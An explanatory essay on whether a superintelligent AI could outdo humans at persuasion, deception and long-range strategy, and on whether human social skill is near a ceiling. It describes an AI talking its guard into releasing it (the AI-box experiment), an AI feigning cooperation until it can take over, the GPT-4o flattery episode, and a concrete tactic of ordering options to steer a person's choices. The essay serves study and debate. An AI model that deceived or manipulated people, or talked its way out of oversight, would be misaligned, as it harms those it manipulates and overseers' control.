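# Could a very capable AI outwit humans at strategy and manipulation, and is human social skill near a ceiling?

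## What the question is and where it came from

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI much better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. People who worry about one usually assume that those tasks include dealing with humans, so it would easily read, persuade, deceive and out-plan people. Others find this the least believable part of the scenario. They can imagine a machine that proves theorems no mathematician can follow, but not one that talks a stubborn person into something they have resolved not to do.

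That disagreement mixes up whether an AI could outwit people with whether anything could be much more socially skilled than the best humans. Answering yes to one question doesn't settle the other. An AI no more persuasive than a first-rate human negotiator would still get the better of most people it met, since most people are not first-rate negotiators, and it could hold many conversations at once. Social skill far above that of the best humans might also be possible, but an AI might never get to use it because its listeners give it only a minute or check what it says with somebody else.

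### Ceilings and headroom

The ceiling of a task is the best performance any intelligence could achieve with the information and actions available. Headroom is the gap between the best human performance and that ceiling.

A task can have almost no headroom because it is easy. In tic-tac-toe, a player who makes no mistakes never loses, and an attentive child can learn to play that way, so B and C are both at the top of the scale. A task can also have no headroom because skill doesn't help. Even a superintelligence that has to call a fair coin before the toss will be right only half the time in the long run, so B and C are both 50 percent.

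Headroom is hard to judge from human performance alone. People play tic-tac-toe very well and can't predict coin tosses, yet a better mind couldn't improve on them at either. The best chess players also looked brilliant, but computer programs now play far better than they do. So when people do badly at a social task, such as guessing how a stranger will vote, their failure alone doesn't show whether a better mind would succeed or whether the result is mostly chance.

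The ceiling also depends on "the information and actions available". Filming the coin in the air with a fast camera raises the ceiling on calling it correctly. If a persuader can send only a single character, the ceiling on persuasion drops to roughly nothing, however clever the persuader is.

### Four abilities that may have four ceilings

Social skill here means the ability to predict, persuade and deceive people, and to bargain with them. Strategic skill means the ability to choose actions that succeed against others who are also making choices, often with hidden information. A poker player needs both. It helps to test predicting, persuading, deceiving and planning against opponents separately, because different things limit each. Bargaining combines all four.

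Forecasts can only be so accurate because some error is irreducible, meaning that no reasoning could remove it given the information available. The human standard of comparison is the superforecaster, a person with a proven record among the most accurate forecasters of world events. If most of a superforecaster's remaining error is irreducible, an AI has little room to do better from the same information. One reason to suspect this is chaos, in which tiny causes grow into large differences, as in the weather.

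Persuasion means changing what someone believes or does by communicating with them, honestly or dishonestly. Experimenters usually measure it by the persuasive effect, which is the shift in an audience's average attitude, in percentage points, compared with a control group. If average support for a policy ends at 46 points among people who talked to the persuader and at 41 among people who didn't, the effect is 5 points. Much of the limit on persuasion comes from the listener, who may not want to change their mind. Throughput, meaning how much content a persuader delivers in a given time, complicates any comparison between humans and machines. An AI may win because it can produce ten relevant facts before a human finishes typing the second, but people disagree about whether that shows more skill. Superpersuasion is persuasive ability clearly beyond that of the most persuasive humans.

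Deception depends heavily on what the victim can check. A lie about the contents of a sealed envelope is safe until someone opens it, but the victim can disprove a lie about the rain by looking out the window. Manipulation is a broader term for influence that works by deceiving people, pressuring them or exploiting weaknesses in their judgment. Some persuasion is manipulation, but persuading someone with an accurate argument is not.

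The ceiling on planning varies with the game, and is much lower in tic-tac-toe than in chess. Outside games, plans depend on forecasts of what other people will do, so a low ceiling on prediction also lowers the ceiling on planning. Planning may still have a higher ceiling than prediction, because a good planner can prepare for several outcomes without knowing which one will happen.

### From the locked room to "social manipulation"

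In the 1960s the mathematician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. He thought it would be the last invention humans needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Vernor Vinge, an academic and science-fiction writer, complained in *Technological Singularity* (1993) that Good had not followed this thought to its most disturbing consequences. Vinge was answering the engineer Eric Drexler, who held that people could confine superhuman machines and use their results safely.

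Vinge called confinement "intrinsically impractical". He asked readers to imagine being locked in their homes with only limited data access to masters who think a million times more slowly. An hour for the masters would be about 114 years for the prisoner, who over years of subjective time would surely find a way out. In another version of the essay, the way out is "helpful advice" that happens to set the prisoner free, so the prisoner escapes by persuasion. Vinge called a fast but otherwise human mind "weak superhumanity". He thought strong superhumanity would differ more deeply from human minds, and he doubted that running a dog's mind at high speed for a thousand years would produce a single human insight. The distinction matters for social skill because it is unclear how much speed alone helps in conversation. A fast mind can spend subjective weeks on each reply, but the listener still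 reads and loses interest at human speed.

By 2001 people on a mailing list were swapping stories about such prisoners. In one from that June, visitors to a confined AI come out with stock tips, marital advice, a famous proof and a pill that cures schizophrenia. The AI never asks for its freedom, but its grateful visitors do, backed by billions of dollars and a crowd on the lawn. The storyteller pointed out that winning them over this way requires no spooky control over anyone's mind.

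The version that lasted was a starker one from 2002, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, published a dialogue between two people about an AI in sealed hardware with a single text channel to its makers. One thinks this arrangement is safe. The other answers that a mind far above human level would persuade its guard to release it, and that no amount of security on the hardware would help, because "Humans are not secure." The first replies that he can always just say no. Yudkowsky's later essay *shut up and do the impossible* describes this as an exchange he had already had many times, with sceptics who could not imagine any words that would change a firm decision.

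Yudkowsky then played the AI himself against human "gatekeepers" in what he called the AI-Box Experiment, whose results he describes as strictly anecdotal evidence. The rules he wrote down afterwards show that the disputed claim was narrow. The person playing the AI may not offer the gatekeeper real money or make real threats. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing the release phrase doesn't count, because the gatekeeper has to decide voluntarily to let the AI out. The gatekeeper must keep talking for the agreed time, can't consult friends and has sole authority over the decision. The game is harder for the AI than real life in some ways, since an actual AI would be free to bribe, and easier in others, since an actual gatekeeper could have colleagues.

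Meanwhile, social ability had entered the definition of superintelligence. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, a paper from the 1990s, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it as an intellect that far surpasses even the ablest people at almost everything, and he listed "social skills" alongside wisdom and creativity in science. His answer to Edge's 2009 question, *What Will Change Everything?*, again counted social intuition as part of intelligence. But the definition doesn't show how far social skill can exceed the human level. If the ceiling is low, nothing can fully meet Bostrom's definition, and a machine could be superhuman at science but only very good with people.

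Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) made the assumption part of a scenario. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, he named six "superpowers" that would matter to an AI seeking control of the world. "Strategizing" would help it reach distant goals and overcome opposition, and "social manipulation" would help it escape human control and win support. The others are intelligence amplification, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. An ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. Bostrom also thought that an AI strong in one area could build up others, so a system good at AI research but clumsy with people could improve its social skills.

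The computer scientist Ernest Davis objected that a large advantage in intelligence need not bring a large advantage in power. Bostrom had compared the gap between a supercomputer and a human to the gap between a human and a mouse. Davis asked whether it might be more like the gap between an elephant and a mouse. Elephants have much larger brains than mice, yet mice get along perfectly well. His objection leaves open whether an AI could be much better than humans at persuasion.

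### Why arguments about takeover need an answer

An AI without a body can produce text and sound and send commands to machines. To act in the physical world, it needs equipment it can operate remotely or people who will act for it. It might get some of the equipment by hacking. But much of what a takeover would require, such as signing contracts, carrying boxes or declining to unplug the AI, still depends on humans, so anyone arguing that an AI could take over needs to explain why people would cooperate.

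*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into three doctrines, and the question matters to each. Holders of the "extinction doctrine" expect humanity to lose control of superintelligent AI. One path they describe is a system that acts cooperative until it is ready to take over, which would require skilled deception and planning. Holders of the "dominance doctrine" expect the AI's owners to stay in charge and overpower everyone else, so a central difference between the two doctrines is how much power the AI would have over its operators. Holders of the "replacement doctrine" expect no takeover, but their concerns include mass manipulation.

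The locked-room scenario has become less relevant since 2002. Developers now routinely connect AI systems to the internet, and users give them the passwords to their accounts. A system with that access has less need to persuade anyone to release it, but it still has reasons to influence people, such as keeping its access or getting them to do physical work.

### How much persuasion is superpersuasion?

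The question "Could an AI be superpersuasive?" is too vague to answer, because "superpersuasive" covers everything from a very good sales pitch to mind control. In 2026, a contributor to the forum LessWrong tried to make the question more precise with a scale of five levels, the fourth split in two.

| Level | What the persuader can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Subhuman | Persuade in some settings, but less well than a friend or a decent salesman | Convincing you of a well-supported idea while explaining it |
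| 2. Ordinary human | Match someone in your life who really wants something | The best car salesman at the local dealership |
| 3. Charismatic leader | Match the most persuasive people in history | Getting you to devote your life to a new cause |
| 4a. Super-personalised or super-numerous leader | Do the same to a great many people at once, with a message fitted to each | Drawing a whole population into one movement by separate private appeals |
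| 4b. Truly hypnotic | Get you to do some things you would never normally do, by means that seem incomprehensible | Reliably setting off behaviour far outside your usual reactions |
| 5. Arbitrary control | Make you do anything your body is capable of | A burst of noise moves your arm an inch to the left |

The author thinks AI has already reached level 1, and would be surprised if anything above 4a were possible, mostly because conversation gives an AI limited control over people. A superhuman chess program loses to a mediocre player if it starts without half its pieces, and the author thinks an AI that can only talk is similarly handicapped. To steer a brain exactly, it would have to learn that brain's state and then produce a precise change in it through ordinary conversation. The author also suspects that difficulty does not rise smoothly. Selling a car to someone who wants one is routine,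 but selling one to someone who doesn't is close to impossible.

The post's view of level 3 is more mixed. Rasputin had great influence over the Russian imperial couple, but largely because they believed he could heal their son, so his influence may have depended more on their situation than on his gifts. The author has doubts even about 4a, because it requires access to a large number of people, and is not convinced that tailoring a message to each individual would do much better than sorting the public into a hundred or so types. The author says the post took a day, and it offers analogies and no data, but it is still useful for finding out what people disagree about.

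The economist Bryan Caplan, for example, has said that no intelligence in the universe could put together ten words that would make him kill himself. He is denying level 5, or at least 4b with a very tight word limit. Yudkowsky's claim that a superhuman mind could "take over a human mind through a text-only terminal" is around 4b, with hours to talk. The story of the grateful visitors barely needs level 2, because the AI gets its way by being useful. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, reports that AI systems out-persuaded expert humans on policy questions and charitable donations, across 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. This is an advantage over skilled humans, and it may count as superpersuasion by the definition above if the experts were good enough. But changing someone's opinion on policy is a much smaller effect than getting them to devote their life to a cause, so Caplan could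 accept all of the study's results without changing his view.

Some of the confusion comes from the word "persuasion". Many people take it to mean only talk, so they imagine a speech so good that everyone agrees with it. Others include bribes, blackmail and elaborate lies, which makes the idea of a very persuasive AI sound much more plausible.

Some writers think an AI could be several levels above any human at predicting, persuading and outmanoeuvring people, as adults are above small children. Their opponents reply that people and events are too unpredictable, and people too hard to influence, for anything to do much better than the best humans. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* gives the view of a third group, who think a modest advantage would be enough if an AI used it on many people at once, or on one well-placed person such as the head of an AI company.

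## The view that there are several levels of skill above humans

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, are among the most confident supporters of this view. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that a superintelligence would kill everyone. A page of its online supplement, *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, gives the answer "Very smart." Bostrom is more guarded. According to *Superintelligence 5*, another of the reading group's summaries of his book, he described a "quality superintelligence" that could do intellectual work humans can't do in practice, even if it were no better or faster at the work they can do, and he said that nobody knows how smart a mind can get.

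The blogger Scott Alexander applied the idea to social skill in his *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016). He argued that manipulation is a skill like any other, and that a mind far beyond ours might learn the hopes and fears of everyone it dealt with. He therefore saw no reason to expect an AI to be like the nerdy human people tend to picture, who is brilliant with machines and clueless with people.

None of these writers has measured how far above human level these skills could go. People who share their view rely on five arguments, some of which support a much bigger gap than others.

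### The coldest day in Athens

Alexander made the simplest argument in a reply to nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous blogger. Nostalgebraist could imagine an AI becoming another L. Ron Hubbard, the founder of Scientology, but not a "super-Hubbard" who could win over people with no taste for cults. Alexander replied that Socrates might have decided nothing gets colder than about 40 degrees Fahrenheit, because Athens seldom did. Absolute zero is about 500 degrees lower, and scientists found it through careful experiments backed by theory.

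The argument is that the highest level of a skill seen so far is unlikely to be the limit unless there is some independent reason to put the limit there, and that nobody has given such a reason for manipulation. So the best manipulator in history is probably not the best possible.

That conclusion is weaker than it looks, because it leaves open whether the limit is far away or very close. A human could probably run the 100 metres faster than Usain Bolt's 9.58 seconds, for example, but nobody expects anyone to run it in six.

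A reader of *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* offered a reason to think humans are close to the limit of persuasive skill. Skill at persuasion has long affected how many children people have, so evolution has probably improved it much more than skill at mathematics. AI might therefore pass humans in mathematics long before it passes them in persuasion. The reader then had doubts, because language models already seemed fairly persuasive.

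But evolution can only improve what it can build. Alexander suggests that human brains may have stopped growing because larger heads wouldn't fit through the birth canal. Cheetahs are fast because evolution favoured speed, but a motorcycle is faster because its designers didn't have to make it out of muscle. However, evolution also made listeners wary, since people who believed everyone they met would have done badly, and this wariness limits how persuasive anyone can be. It seems fair to expect less room to improve on humans in persuasion than in mathematics, but not to conclude that there is almost none.

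### Similar brains, very different influence

Alexander also denied that Hubbard was at the top of the human range. He put Hitler a level higher and Muhammad a level above Hitler, and he worried about the level above Muhammad. He said he was ranking Muhammad's genius for creating a movement, not calling him evil or manipulative. In 1919 Hitler joined a party of about 55 members that later became the Nazi Party, and by 1933 he was chancellor of Germany. Muhammad was a merchant who converted his family and then his friends, left his city under pressure, won over another one and came back with an army. He ruled Arabia when he died at 62.

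All of these people had human brains of ordinary size and design. Alexander points out in the FAQ that no further evolution was needed to get from an average person to Einstein, only random variation in structures that everyone has. If variation that small separates the founder of a world religion from someone who can't persuade a few friends, then a mind that could differ from ours much more should be able to reach much higher levels of skill.

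Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point about strategy. Groups of humans have repeatedly used fairly small advantages in technology and planning to dominate other groups, with no real difference in brains, as the Spanish conquistadors did. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, wrote about this in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020). Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in 1532 with fewer than 200. Afonso de Albuquerque seized a string of ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, a small country on the other side of Africa. Diplomacy mattered as much as gunpowder, at least for Cortés, since most of the army that took the Aztec capital came from local peoples who had their own quarrel with the Aztecs.

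These men's successes may owe more to circumstance than to skill. Rasputin needed an imperial couple with a sick child, and Hitler needed a lost war and mass unemployment. Smallpox helped both Cortés and Pizarro, and Pizarro also arrived at the end of an Inca civil war. Alexander anticipated this objection in Hitler's case, writing that racism and discontent have been everywhere forever, but there has only been one Hitler.

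But luck alone can also produce a single winner. Suppose 10,000 agitators each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of taking over a country, whatever their talents. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 63 percent, and whoever does will look like a genius afterwards.

One way to separate luck from skill is to see whether winners win again somewhere else. Most famous politicians rose once, in one country, which luck could easily explain. Lyndon Johnson is a better case for skill, because in Robert Caro's biography he comes to dominate his college campus, then a club of congressional aides, then the United States Senate. The three conquerors also succeeded separately, on different continents, and Afonso had no epidemic to help him. But they shared ocean-going ships, steel weapons and a tradition of overseas conquest, so their victories are better evidence of what a lead in equipment and experience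 can do than of extraordinary individual ability.

A comment under *why do people think humans are stupid* also mixes gaps in knowledge with gaps in intelligence. The commenter bases their intuition about AI on gaps between humans, such as a medieval lord facing someone who can make gunpowder, or protesters facing a lobbyist. The lord mostly lacks knowledge, as the commenter concedes, but the protesters' disadvantage is closer to one of intelligence.

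Even if talent explains most of the difference between people, the range of human skill can't show where improvement stops. Eight-year-olds play tic-tac-toe far better than four-year-olds, yet the game leaves them no room for further improvement.

### Speed, copies and practice

The argument from structural advantages works even if history's great persuaders were mostly lucky. An AI that imitates the best human persuaders should be possible in principle, since human brains can already persuade that well. Such an AI would also have advantages no human has. It could remember everything the listener had ever told it and test each reply on a simulated listener before sending it, and it would never get tired or lose its temper. It could ignore any of these that didn't help, so it should end up at least a little better than the best human.

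Yudkowsky and Soares estimate how much faster than a brain a computer could run. Transistors can switch billions of times a second, while the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times a second. If a computer needed a thousand transistor operations in a row to do the work of one firing, a chip switching a billion times a second could do the work of a million firings in a row every second, 10,000 times the neuron's rate. They present this as a cautious estimate of what physics allows, not a prediction of how many operations simulating a real neuron would take. At that speed, a two-second pause in a conversation would give the AI the equivalent of more than five hours to choose its next sentence.

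According to the same page of the supplement, such minds could copy themselves and trade experiences. A salesman who has ten conversations a day, 250 days a year, will have had 100,000 after forty years. A chatbot that holds a million conversations a day reaches that number in under two and a half hours, and its developer can train every copy on all of them. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* says that a god who actually answers prayers is much easier to sell, and copies give an AI time for every follower, which no cult leader has had.

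However, practice only helps a learner who finds out how each attempt went. A chess program can play against itself many times and gets a result from every game, whereas an AI practising persuasion would seldom find out whether a listener still agreed a month later. If it practises on simulated people instead, it gets good at persuading the simulation, and real people may react differently.

Even so, crude feedback can have large effects. GPT-4o, a model behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, often flattered its users, and when OpenAI withdrew it in 2025, many of them demanded it back. In *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, another page of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares stress that the model wasn't trying to recruit supporters, and ask what a smart AI could do if it were. The case shows that software can win loyalty without any plan. But these users were asking for something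 they already enjoyed, so it provides little evidence about people who don't want to be influenced.

Vinge's doubt about speed alone also applies to copies. Bostrom distinguished a collective superintelligence, made of many smaller minds, from a quality superintelligence. The collective kind is best at jobs that can be divided into parts and done in parallel, such as writing to a million voters. Changing one stubborn person's mind is much harder to divide, although some copies could draft replies while others guessed how the listener would take them. Bostrom thought that each kind of superintelligence could eventually produce the others, so a large number of fast, ordinary minds might design a better one.

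AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* objects that there is a limit to how well a human brain's behavior can be predicted. A reader replied in the comments that even if omniscience is impossible, there can still be plenty of room above human ability. The reader expects that people will eventually be able to build an AI that does the work of 10 trillion unusually smart humans, each thinking at a hundred times normal speed. It is hard to believe that such an AI would gain nothing in dealing with people, but we can't tell from that figure how much it would gain.

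### Tactics nobody has thought of

A beginner at chess can't list the moves a grandmaster will find, because anyone who could list them would be a much better player. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, calls an agent "cognitively uncontainable" in some area when we can't hold all its possible strategies in our heads. A strong chess program is uncontainable for a novice within the game, but the novice can still be sure it won't reach out and knock the board over.

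In a stronger form, the agent knows facts we don't, and we wouldn't recognise its solution even if we saw it in advance. The example on Arbital, the website that hosted the essay, is someone in the eleventh century who wants to cool a house. They would understand running river water over the walls, but not a sketch of an air conditioner, because they don't know the physics that makes it work.

Yudkowsky can apply this to social skill only if humans don't know all the rules of human psychology. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* calls psychology a "rich domain", roughly one that is too large and irregular for us to search and where our knowledge doesn't let us rule much out. If that is right, a better mind might find ways of influencing people that no human has imagined, and we can't easily set a low limit on how well those methods would work.

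He tells sceptics to picture a computer security expert rather than a very good debater. The expert looks for any path through a system, including ones its designers never considered. Human experts have already found some very strange paths. In *Video-Based Cryptanalysis*, researchers recovered a secret key from a phone by filming the power light on a pair of speakers plugged into the same USB hub. Each step of the encryption drew a slightly different amount of power, which made the light flicker faintly. Because the camera scanned each frame line by line, the researchers could modify it to measure the light far more often than sixty times a second, its frame rate.

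The closest equivalent for human brains is the optical illusion. *A New Way to Discover Optical Illusions*, also from the book's supplement, lists several that nobody could have produced fifty years ago except by an unlikely accident. Researchers built the "curvature blindness" illusion from first principles in about 2017. In 2022 Bruno Laeng and his collaborators published a study of an apparently expanding black hole that makes people's pupils widen as if they were about to enter a dark place. Illusions generally keep working on people who know about them, so being stubborn doesn't protect against them. But widening someone's pupils is very different from changing their decisions, and whether anyone could manipulate beliefs in a similar way is an open question.

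Yudkowsky gives the example of someone who is certain that no words could move him and concludes that he can safely keep talking to the AI, which is what the AI would like him to think. Alexander goes further and imagines a pattern of buzzes and hums that hypnotises listeners, though he says it sounds silly to him too. Yudkowsky also cites his own success in the AI-Box Experiment. In *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?* he says that one gatekeeper bet $20 against nothing and lost. He has never published that conversation, but whatever tactic he used was a human one, so his success can't show that there are tactics beyond human reach.

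If the argument is only that unknown tactics may exist, nothing could refute it. When an AI fails to persuade someone, a believer can say that it wasn't smart enough, and when people learn to resist one tactic, there may be another. Even games with a known ceiling don't settle the matter. Arbital admits that tic-tac-toe has one, but adds that an AI with internet access could offer a bystander $20,000 to punch its human opponent in the face. In this form, the argument is a reason not to rule out a high ceiling, but not a reason to expect one.

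The view becomes testable when someone names a limit and gives a reason for it. Yudkowsky accepts some limits. He thinks even a superintelligence couldn't cross the universe much faster than light, because physics seems to forbid it and because faster aliens would probably have got here already. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* similarly argues that the physics of energy is so well understood that humans have probably at least considered any power source a superintelligence would build.

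Nobody understands persuasion that well, but a persuader who can send only a single character is firmly limited, because an experimenter could try every key on the keyboard. Ten words from a vocabulary of 20,000 make about 10^43 possible messages. Most are gibberish, but the rest are still too many to check. Caplan's claim that no ten words would make him kill himself may therefore be true, but nobody could prove it by trying them all.

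Evidence can also weaken the argument without refuting it. The Future of Life Institute explains that the Go program AlphaGo won without building the visible lead in territory that people expected from a strong player. If unknown tactics matter in persuasion, stronger AI models should sometimes persuade people in ways that puzzle experts. If models instead keep getting much better at everything else while their persuasive effect stays flat, or grows only because they use familiar methods more heavily, supporters of the argument could still wait for the next model, but they would have less and less reason to expect a surprise.

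### Steering someone whose preferences conflict

The last argument requires only ordinary tactics. People's preferences conflict, and anyone who can see the conflicts can use them to steer people. An AI that has read years of someone's messages might see conflicts that the person has never noticed.

Suppose a traveller is choosing between three hotels. She compares them two at a time and prefers whichever is better on at least two of the three things she cares about.

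| Hotel | Price per night | Walk to the beach | Room size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alba | $90 | 15 minutes | 20 square metres |
| Bella | $100 | 5 minutes | 15 square metres |
| Costa | $110 | 10 minutes | 25 square metres |

She prefers Alba to Bella because it is cheaper and has bigger rooms. She prefers Bella to Costa because it is cheaper and closer to the beach. But she also prefers Costa to Alba because it is closer to the beach and has bigger rooms. Each choice is sensible, but together they form a cycle.

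Suppose she has booked Alba, and a travel agent charges $10 to change a booking. If each improvement is worth more than $10 to her, she pays to move from Alba to Costa, then to Bella, then back to Alba. She now has the room she started with and $30 less. After a hundred rounds she would have lost $3,000. Philosophers and economists call this a money pump.

Real people don't pay for a hundred rounds. After the first, the traveller can see that she is back at Alba and has lost money. She may then drop the shortcut of comparing hotels two at a time, compare all three together and pick one, or she may decide that the differences aren't worth $10. She will probably also wonder why the agent keeps calling.

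A subtler agent could exploit the order in which he offers the hotels, without charging for changes or taking the traveller round the full circle. Suppose Bella pays him a commission. He first asks her to choose between Alba and Costa, and she picks Costa. Then he mentions Bella, and she prefers it to Costa. If he had wanted to sell her Alba, he would have started with Bella and Costa. She chooses whichever hotel he offers last, and there is no bill or repeated offer to make her suspicious. An ordinary human agent could do this once he knew her preferences, so an AI's advantage would be in finding such conflicts in many people, about things that matter more than hotels.

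The trick works only among options that each beat one of the others. Suppose a fourth hotel costs more than these three, is further from the beach and has smaller rooms. It loses every comparison, so no order of offers will lead her to it. To sell her that hotel, the agent would have to change what she wants or lie about the room.

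## The view that humans are already near the ceiling

Sceptics can accept that an agent could steer a traveller between three hotels she likes about equally. They doubt that any agent, however intelligent, could do much better than a good human salesman at selling her a fourth hotel that is worse in every way. Some think that chance mostly determines what happens in the world. Others think that evolution has already made people about as good at manipulation as anything can be, or that words alone give a speaker too little influence over a listener.

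### Two predictions that could turn out wrong

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor state the view as testable predictions. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they predict that AI won't "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting world events such as elections, above all when the humans work in teams and have simple software to help them. They make the same prediction for "persuading people to act against their own self-interest".

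They think machines far outperform humans at chess because the game rewards very fast calculation, which few real-world tasks do. Where speed does matter, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, people build a narrow automatic tool for the fast part and stay in charge of the rest. They also think much of the error in forecasting and persuasion is irreducible, which limits how well anyone can do, and that human performance is "essentially near that limit".

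But humans have limits besides speed. Predicting a protein's shape from its chemical sequence doesn't require fast reflexes. Biologists worked on the problem for decades, and in 2020 the AI system AlphaFold beat all their methods by a wide margin. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 known structures, and that no archive of comparable elections is that large.

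The word "meaningfully" is also vague. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that they don't know how much to allow for minor human failings such as limited patience or poor calibration. (A forecaster is well calibrated if the things she calls 70 percent likely happen about 70 percent of the time.) If an AI got its way with its fortieth polite message, when a human would have given up after ten, they could say that this is only patience and doesn't count, even though the patience changed the outcome.

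They stress self-interest because they think persuasion experiments usually leave it out. In one set of tests, some participants only had to say whether they believed a claim, and others donated a £20 bonus to charity, though people often give to charity without pressure. Neither result shows whether an AI could talk someone into doing something dangerous.

Acting against your own self-interest is hard to define, though. A woman who wires her savings to a swindler thinks she is making money. If her case counts, professional con artists already get people to act against their self-interest every day, and the prediction is only that AI won't be much better at it than they are. If her case doesn't count, the prediction leaves out most of what people fear from a deceptive AI.

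Narayanan and Kapoor also object to the usual comparison, as they see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who are using AI. Kevin Kelly, who writes The Technium, had earlier argued that "smarter than humans" is meaningless because intelligence has many dimensions. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), by Alexander, Kokotajlo and others for the AI Futures Project, responds by citing a joke paper from 2017. Although a jumbo jet is clearly larger than a human, the joke paper uses the same kind of reasoning to argue that no machine could ever be larger than a human, since nobody can say whether size means height, weight or volume.

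Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a human working with a chess program can hardly do better than defer to it. If forecasters likewise end up copying the AI's number, a tie between the AI and the humans who use it won't measure human skill.

The AI Futures Project writers agree that some prediction error is irreducible, but they see no reason why the limit should fall at the human level. They imagine someone in earlier years claiming that the best forecasters of the time had reached the limit. That person would have named professional pundits in 1980, individual superforecasters in 2010, and teams of superforecasters without special tools in 2020, and would have been wrong each time. However, this doesn't show how much room for improvement remains, because forecasters would also have passed each supposed limit if the improvements were shrinking.

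They also point out that the most skilled person in a village loses to the most skilled person in a city, who loses to the best in the world. If skill follows a bell curve, the best person in a village of 100 will on average be about 2.5 standard deviations (the usual unit of spread) above the mean, the best in a city of a million about 4.9, and the best of the world's 8 billion about 6.4. The world has 8,000 times as many people as the city, but its best person is only 1.5 standard deviations better. Records would therefore rise slowly even if the ceiling were very far off, so slow progress at the top is poor evidence that humans have reached it. Finding that the top hundred forecasters all had nearly the same skill would be better evidence.

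Alexander and his colleagues concede that forecasting was a good choice of example and may have little room left for improvement. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Alexander says he has thought about this prediction longer than any of Narayanan and Kapoor's others "without being able to find any decisive refutation". By then the best AI forecasters were roughly level with the best humans. He calls forecasting a great test case. If AIs level off there, he argues, Narayanan and Kapoor may also be right about persuasion, at least for the near term. If AIs keep improving, people should worry that other skills will go the same way. He expects a decisive answer within two years.

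It may be decisive about forecasting, but I wouldn't stretch it to persuasion.

Chance limits forecasting, while the listener's own wishes limit persuasion. An AI could therefore forecast better than every superforecaster and still fail to sell a hotel to someone who doesn't want one.

In a follow-up, Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Alexander responds to an argument that AIs will level off. The argument draws on a 2010 study, coauthored by Daniel Reeves, of prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability. The markets beat simple statistical models by only about 3 percent on sports and 6 percent on box office revenue. If bettors could barely improve on a formula, the argument goes, perhaps there was little left to know. Alexander replies that sports leagues try to keep results uncertain, with salary caps and player drafts, whereas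 some geopolitical questions are easy, such as whether the United States will bomb Canada next month.

He is about 70 percent confident that AIs will go far beyond the best humans, but by "far beyond" he means a fairly modest improvement. If a prediction market gives a 50 percent chance to an event that is going to happen, he roughly estimates that the best possible AI would on average give it between 54 and 62 percent. Alexander would be delighted with that, but Narayanan and Kapoor might say that 54 percent isn't meaningfully better than 50.

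### Why long plans may gain least from extra thinking

The computer scientists Barak and Edelman argue in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022) that an AI unable to predict elections much better than humans wouldn't be a better strategist either, at least over long periods. They don't expect AI to win control of the world by playing what they call "3-dimensional chess".

The further ahead a plan reaches, the more accidents can upset it. Extra thinking helps a planner make better use of what she knows, but it doesn't let her foresee accidents. So it helps a lot with tasks that last an hour, and much less with plans that last ten years. If human leaders already get most of the available benefit from long-term planning, they can use AI for the short tasks and compete successfully against a deceptive AI with long-term plans, as they already do against human schemers.

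A simple version of the argument relies on chaos. Suppose the errors in a planner's picture of the world double every month, so that after ten months they are about a thousand times as large and the picture is useless. Making her first picture twice as accurate would gain her one month. To plan twenty months ahead, she would have to make it about a thousand times as accurate, which she couldn't do by thinking harder about the same facts.

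Uncertainty also harms complicated reasoning more than simple reasoning. For example, suppose a lamp is wired to 21 switches, and flipping any one of them changes whether the lamp is on. A spy reports the position of every switch, but each report has a 10 percent chance of being wrong. Even a perfect reasoner using these reports will predict the lamp's state correctly only 50.5 percent of the time. If the spy instead reports how 21 committee members will vote, with the same error rate and each member equally likely to vote either way, counting the reported votes will identify the winner about 80 percent of the time. A superintelligence would have its biggest advantage over humans in problems like the lamp, but noise makes the lamp almost unpredictable for everyone, while the vote can be predicted by counting, which humans can also do.

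One reply is that chaos doesn't make everything about the future unpredictable. Nobody can predict whether it will rain in Oslo on 14 January two years from now, but it will probably be cold. Many slow processes, such as the ageing of a population or the building of a power station, are much easier to forecast than daily events. A planner can start from forecasts of these processes and work backwards.

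Planners can also revise their plans along the way. A driver can't predict each gust of wind on a two-hour journey, but she gets home by correcting the steering whenever the car drifts. An AI that was better than humans only at short tasks could pursue a ten-year goal in the same way, by responding well to each surprise. This seems to be the most damaging reply to Barak and Edelman, because it implies that the short-term advantage they grant to AI would become a long-term one. The reply depends on mistakes being correctable, though, and an AI whose plot is discovered early may not get the chance to continue.

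Even a small advantage in foresight can help a great deal against an opponent. In June 1944 Allied forecasters spotted a short break in the storms over the English Channel. The Germans expected the bad weather to continue, and Field Marshal Rommel was at home for his wife's birthday when the invasion began. But the Allies had far more weather reports from the Atlantic, so a cleverer German forecaster might have done no better with the reports he had.

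Some readers objected that the essay's argument seems to imply that nobody is much better than anybody else at long-term planning. The reply was that intelligence matters up to a point and that humans have passed it. Otherwise, according to this reply, the most intelligent people would have a distinct advantage as chief executives and political leaders, which doesn't seem to be the case.

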